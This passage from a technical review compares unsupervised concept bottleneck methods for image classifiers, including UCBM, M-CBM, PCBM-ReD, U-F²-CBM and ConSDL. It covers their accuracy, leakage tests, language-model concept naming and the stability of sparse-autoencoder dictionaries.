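| Places-365 | 1,825 | 162 | 24.7 | 46.1 |

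On ImageNet, the gate lets through 1.4% of the concepts, while a label-free bottleneck on the same task used 4,238 of its 4,521 concepts. The last two columns suggest that the practical gain is smaller than this difference, since most of the extra concepts contributed very little. On CUB, a reader would look at about five concepts with or without the gate.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. In VLG-CBM, a language model lists concepts for each class and an object detector searches the images for them.

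| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places-365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9 | 76.7 | 53.7 |
| UCBM without gate | 79.8 | 75.2 | 52.4 |
| UCBM | 79.3 | 75.0 | 51.2 |
| VLG-CBM | 78.8 | 75.4 | 51.7 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 78.1 | 74.4 | 50.7 |

UCBM loses between 1.6 and 2.5 points compared with the original network. The loss is larger with two other backbones on ImageNet, at 3.1 points for a vision transformer and 4.1 for an Inception network.

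### A leakage test with random directions

As with S²COPE's phrases, enough concepts of any kind can give high accuracy. With 3,000 concepts and 2,048 features, the similarities determine the direction of the feature vector, so random directions would work just as well as the concepts.

Schrodi and colleagues used this to test for leakage. They compared the discovered directions with random ones while lowering $k$, so that fewer concepts passed the gate. On all three datasets, accuracy fell quickly with random directions but stayed high down to a much lower $k$ with the discovered ones. The predictive power of the few concepts that pass the gate therefore comes from the discovered directions.

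However, the test doesn't show that the directions stand for visible parts. A dictionary with one direction per class would do even better, because a single active concept would be enough to classify an image. Some of UCBM's concepts may each stand for a whole class in this way. For at least 22 ImageNet classes, including goldfish, great grey owl, harp and pool table, the prediction typically depends on only one concept. Some of these concepts could be real parts or textures, such as the interlocking outlines of a jigsaw puzzle. Predictions for golden retrievers and other dog breeds, which look more alike, use around 13 concepts.

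Tests that remove part of an image provide more direct evidence. When Schrodi and colleagues removed the blade from a picture of a saw, the similarity of the saw-blade concept fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. Removing an ostrich's head and neck, a rabbit's ears or a guitar's neck pushed the matching concepts out of the top five. However, the researchers tested only four images and did not remove other parts for comparison, so removing the ostrich's legs, for example, might have weakened the same concept.

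The researchers also looked at the nine best-matching crops for each of 100 random ImageNet concepts and judged that 12 of the concepts mixed unrelated things. The true number is probably higher, because the best matches tend to be the most uniform. In a separate study, ten people with machine-learning backgrounds compared 200 pairs of explanations. They found UCBM's easier to understand in about two thirds of cases and the label-free model's in about 15%. One reason may be that label-free explanations often include things that aren't in the picture. In 11 examples chosen by the researchers, with five concepts each, 49 of UCBM's 55 concepts were visible, compared with 14 for the label-free model.

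Because the last layer is linear, people can also correct it with simple arithmetic. One photograph of a tench (a freshwater fish) scored 7.05 for "tench" and 7.71 for "eel". The main tench concept contributed 5.27 with a weight of 0.34, so its activation was about 15.5, and raising the weight by 0.043 would have closed the gap. GPT-4o, a model that can read images and text, used the contribution in place of the activation and suggested raising the weight by 0.125. Schrodi and colleagues had expected some edits to be too strong, so they searched for a scaling factor, which halved this one. The photograph was then classified correctly, and the number of correct classifications among the 50,000 test images rose by three.

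### M-CBM: naming the directions and learning them again

UCBM's concepts come without names. GPT-4o often suggested good ones, but it called one concept "motorcycle racing" when the crops also showed a cyclist and a baseball player, and "safety equipment" would have fitted better. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) make naming part of training their Mechanistic CBM, or M-CBM. (A different De Santis led the work on LCBM.) M-CBM takes four steps.

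1. A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary. Its encoder computes the coefficients $h$ in one pass, and its decoder rebuilds the features:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top(a-b)+b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

2. GPT-4.1, another model that reads images and text, names each unit. It receives ten images that strongly activate the unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Its instructions forbid class names. Units with nearly identical names are merged into one concept.
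3. GPT-4.1 then labels up to 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, about half of them images that activated the unit. It sees 25 images at a time, next to a grid of the unit's 25 strongest examples.
4. A new concept layer learns to predict these labels from the frozen features, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the concept layer.

On CUB, the autoencoder used about eight units per image. When De Santis and colleagues passed the rebuilt features to the original classifier, it kept about 98% of its accuracy on CUB and 97% on ImageNet. This is good evidence that the directions contain most of what the network needs for its decisions. After removing rarely active units and merging similar names, they had 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet.

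### Accuracy with five concepts per decision

Comparing concept models by accuracy alone rewards those that use many concepts. De Santis and colleagues therefore count how many concepts a decision depends on. For one image and one class, the contribution of concept $k$ is the absolute value of its output $g_k$ times its weight $w_k$. The number of contributing concepts, or NCC, is the smallest number whose contributions reach 95% of the total:

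$$\mathrm{NCC} = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{s=1}^{m} u_{(s)} \ge 0.95\sum_k u_k\Big\}, \qquad u_k = |g_k\,w_k|,$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the largest contribution, $u_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on. The published figure averages this number over all images and all classes.

For a photograph of a great grey shrike, "black mask across eyes" contributed 4.64, "gray body with white underparts" 1.75, "white wingbars on gray wings" 1.60, and two weaker concepts 0.30 and 0.23. The three largest contributions make up 94% of the 8.52 total and the four largest make up 97%, so the count is four.

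A stronger sparsity penalty lowers the average count. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the penalty set for an average of five.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1 | 64.6 | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |

M-CBM leads on all three datasets in the comparison, which doesn't include UCBM. The two can be roughly compared on CUB, where both started from a ResNet-18 with the same accuracy. UCBM scored 75.0% there and needed 5.3 concepts to account for 95% of a prediction. The comparison is rough because that count covers only the predicted class, but it gives no reason to think that M-CBM is more accurate.

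De Santis and colleagues left out the original VLG-CBM because of how it labels images. It assigns each concept to particular classes and searches for the concept only in images of those classes. A concept assigned to one species is therefore never marked as present in a photograph of another, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. When they replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB, with an average of only 1.5 contributing concepts. They concluded that the model was effectively a black box and instead tested a version that searches for every concept in every image. The labeling problem also weakens the earlier comparison with UCBM, in which the original VLG-CBM did slightly better on CUB and Places-365.

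M-CBM failed a milder form of the same test. Real concept names gave clearly better accuracy than random ones with three to five contributing concepts, but about the same accuracy with ten or more. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of contributing concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

### What the machine-made labels change

M-CBM needs no human concept labels. Instead, GPT-4.1 produces up to 1,000 labels for each concept in step 3. The directions found in the network determine which concept names GPT-4.1 proposes and which images it labels. The final concept units learn from these labels, and the finished classifier does not use the autoencoder's units.

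De Santis and colleagues chose this design because a name is only a guess about what a unit does. For example, a unit might respond to white wingbars on perched birds, and GPT-4.1 might call it "white wingbars". If GPT-4.1 labels wingbars accurately, the new unit should learn to detect them whether or not the bird is perched. It then fits the name better but no longer quite matches the original network's concept. If GPT-4.1 labels badly, the new unit may match neither the name nor the original concept. M-CBM therefore discovers a list of candidate concepts, and its concept layer is closer to a supervised bottleneck with machine annotations.

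The annotator, GPT-4.1, agreed with the human labels for CUB's attributes 69.5% of the time when it saw images in grids of 25, and 74.0% when it saw them one at a time. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have raised the cost from about $370 to $9,250.

When the open-source model InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1, it gave the concepts more generic names and more of them merged, leaving 1,768 concepts for ImageNet. The method for finding directions stayed the same. Accuracy with five contributing concepts fell from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet, but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on CUB. De Santis and colleagues suggest that CUB may have suffered less because leakage makes up for poor labels there.

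### Two methods that describe features in words

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) introduces PCBM-ReD, a method developed for CLIP that also starts with a sparse autoencoder. One model describes the images that activate each unit, and a language model turns the descriptions into short phrases and scores them. Because CLIP represents text and images in the same space, PCBM-ReD can then approximate an image's features as a sum of a few phrase vectors. It classifies from this approximation and discards the remainder. Its accuracy averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, against 87.38% for a linear classifier on CLIP's full features.

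As in M-CBM, the autoencoder's units only help to produce a vocabulary. The coefficients then rebuild the features, and a phrase can help with this without describing the picture. For example, the top phrase for a Tibetan terrier, a breed without stripes, was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

U-F²-CBM is unsupervised in a different sense. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a small network to map a frozen classifier's features into the space of a text encoder, so that their similarities to the class names reproduce the classifier's predictions. The similarity between the mapped features and any other word then gives that word's score for the image. The concepts are 20,000 common English words, minus those too close to the class names, so the method doesn't discover them. It doesn't train the final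 weights either, since a word's weight for a class is the similarity between the word and the class name.

A ResNet-50 converted this way scored 73.9% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% before the conversion. The mapping was trained only on class names, so if "fins" lies near "goldfish" in the text space, the word will probably score highly whenever the classifier predicts a goldfish, even when the fins aren't visible.

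### Whether a second run finds the same concepts

If the directions are the network's own concepts, repeating the search on the same network should find them again. The accuracy figures for UCBM and M-CBM don't test this. Both groups averaged accuracy over three training runs, but Schrodi and colleagues kept the discovered directions fixed across runs, and De Santis and colleagues reused the same labels. Their small margins of error therefore don't include variation in the concepts.

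Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured that variation by training each type of sparse autoencoder three times on the same features, changing only the random seed. They then paired the directions from two runs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and calculated how well each pair's activations correlated across images. The table gives the average correlation for two image networks over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity.

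| Method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Autoencoder that keeps the top *k* units | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 |

M-CBM uses the standard type. In the largest CLIP dictionary, only about 4,000 of the 12,288 directions had close counterparts in the other runs (a cosine similarity above 0.7). Two people who ran the same search on the same network could therefore get quite different explanations of the same decision. M-CBM's dictionaries are smaller, between a quarter and four times the number of features, which may make them more stable. Choi and colleagues did not test CRAFT, the method behind UCBM.

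ConSDL, their own method, has no encoder. For each image, it searches for the best coefficients under the current dictionary, then adjusts their sizes without the sparsity penalty, which would shrink them. Another penalty keeps directions that are active together from becoming near-duplicates. In the largest CLIP dictionary, about 9,000 directions were stable. Training took more than 11 times as long as training a standard autoencoder.

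A method could find the same wrong directions on every run, so stability doesn't guarantee correctness. In tests on artificial data with known directions, though, agreement between runs correlated with accuracy across methods, at 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the coefficients. ConSDL recovered the true directions almost perfectly in these tests. However, real features may not be sparse sums of directions, and no one has yet reported building a concept classifier on ConSDL.

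Even a stable method doesn't produce one definitive list of concepts. In a small ConSDL dictionary for CLIP, one direction represented golden retrievers. In a dictionary four times as large, six directions corresponded to it, representing features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Whether the network appears to have one golden-retriever concept or several narrower ones therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

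### What the new classifier inherits

Because these models start from a trained network, they are highly accurate and useful for inspecting a classifier already in use, but they also inherit its faults. UCBM was about as biased towards texture over shape as the original network and about as robust to distorted images. Its accuracy was 100% for ostriches and 20% for laptops, compared with 100% and 16% for the original network.

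The classifier's shortcuts also carry over to the concept model, but the explanation may make them visible, so that a developer can test for them. For a photograph of a bridegroom, M-CBM's largest contribution, 4.07, came from "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", while the man's suit and tie contributed 1.62. For a dumbbell, the top concept in U-F²-CBM was a lifted arm, which reflects a known bias in ImageNet, where most dumbbells appear in someone's hand.

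Automatic naming can make it harder to spot a classifier's shortcuts. M-CBM used several terms about skin tone when recognising harmless moles, which could be a serious shortcut in a medical classifier. De Santis and colleagues think it more likely that GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting on the images. Gong and colleagues instructed their language model to give low scores to shortcuts such as backgrounds. This produces a more sensible list of phrases, but it doesn't remove the background from CLIP's features, and combinations of the remaining phrases may still encode it. The shortcut would then be missing from the explanation shown to the user.

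Directions that stand for whole classes are harder to avoid. UCBM and M-CBM take their concepts from the last features before the classifier, where training pulls images of the same class together most strongly. A dictionary fitted there will tend to find directions for classes or groups of similar classes. A sparsity penalty strengthens this tendency by merging parts that always occur together, as in SENN. Schrodi and colleagues suggest also taking concepts from earlier layers, where a network may represent windows and wheels separately before it combines them into a car.
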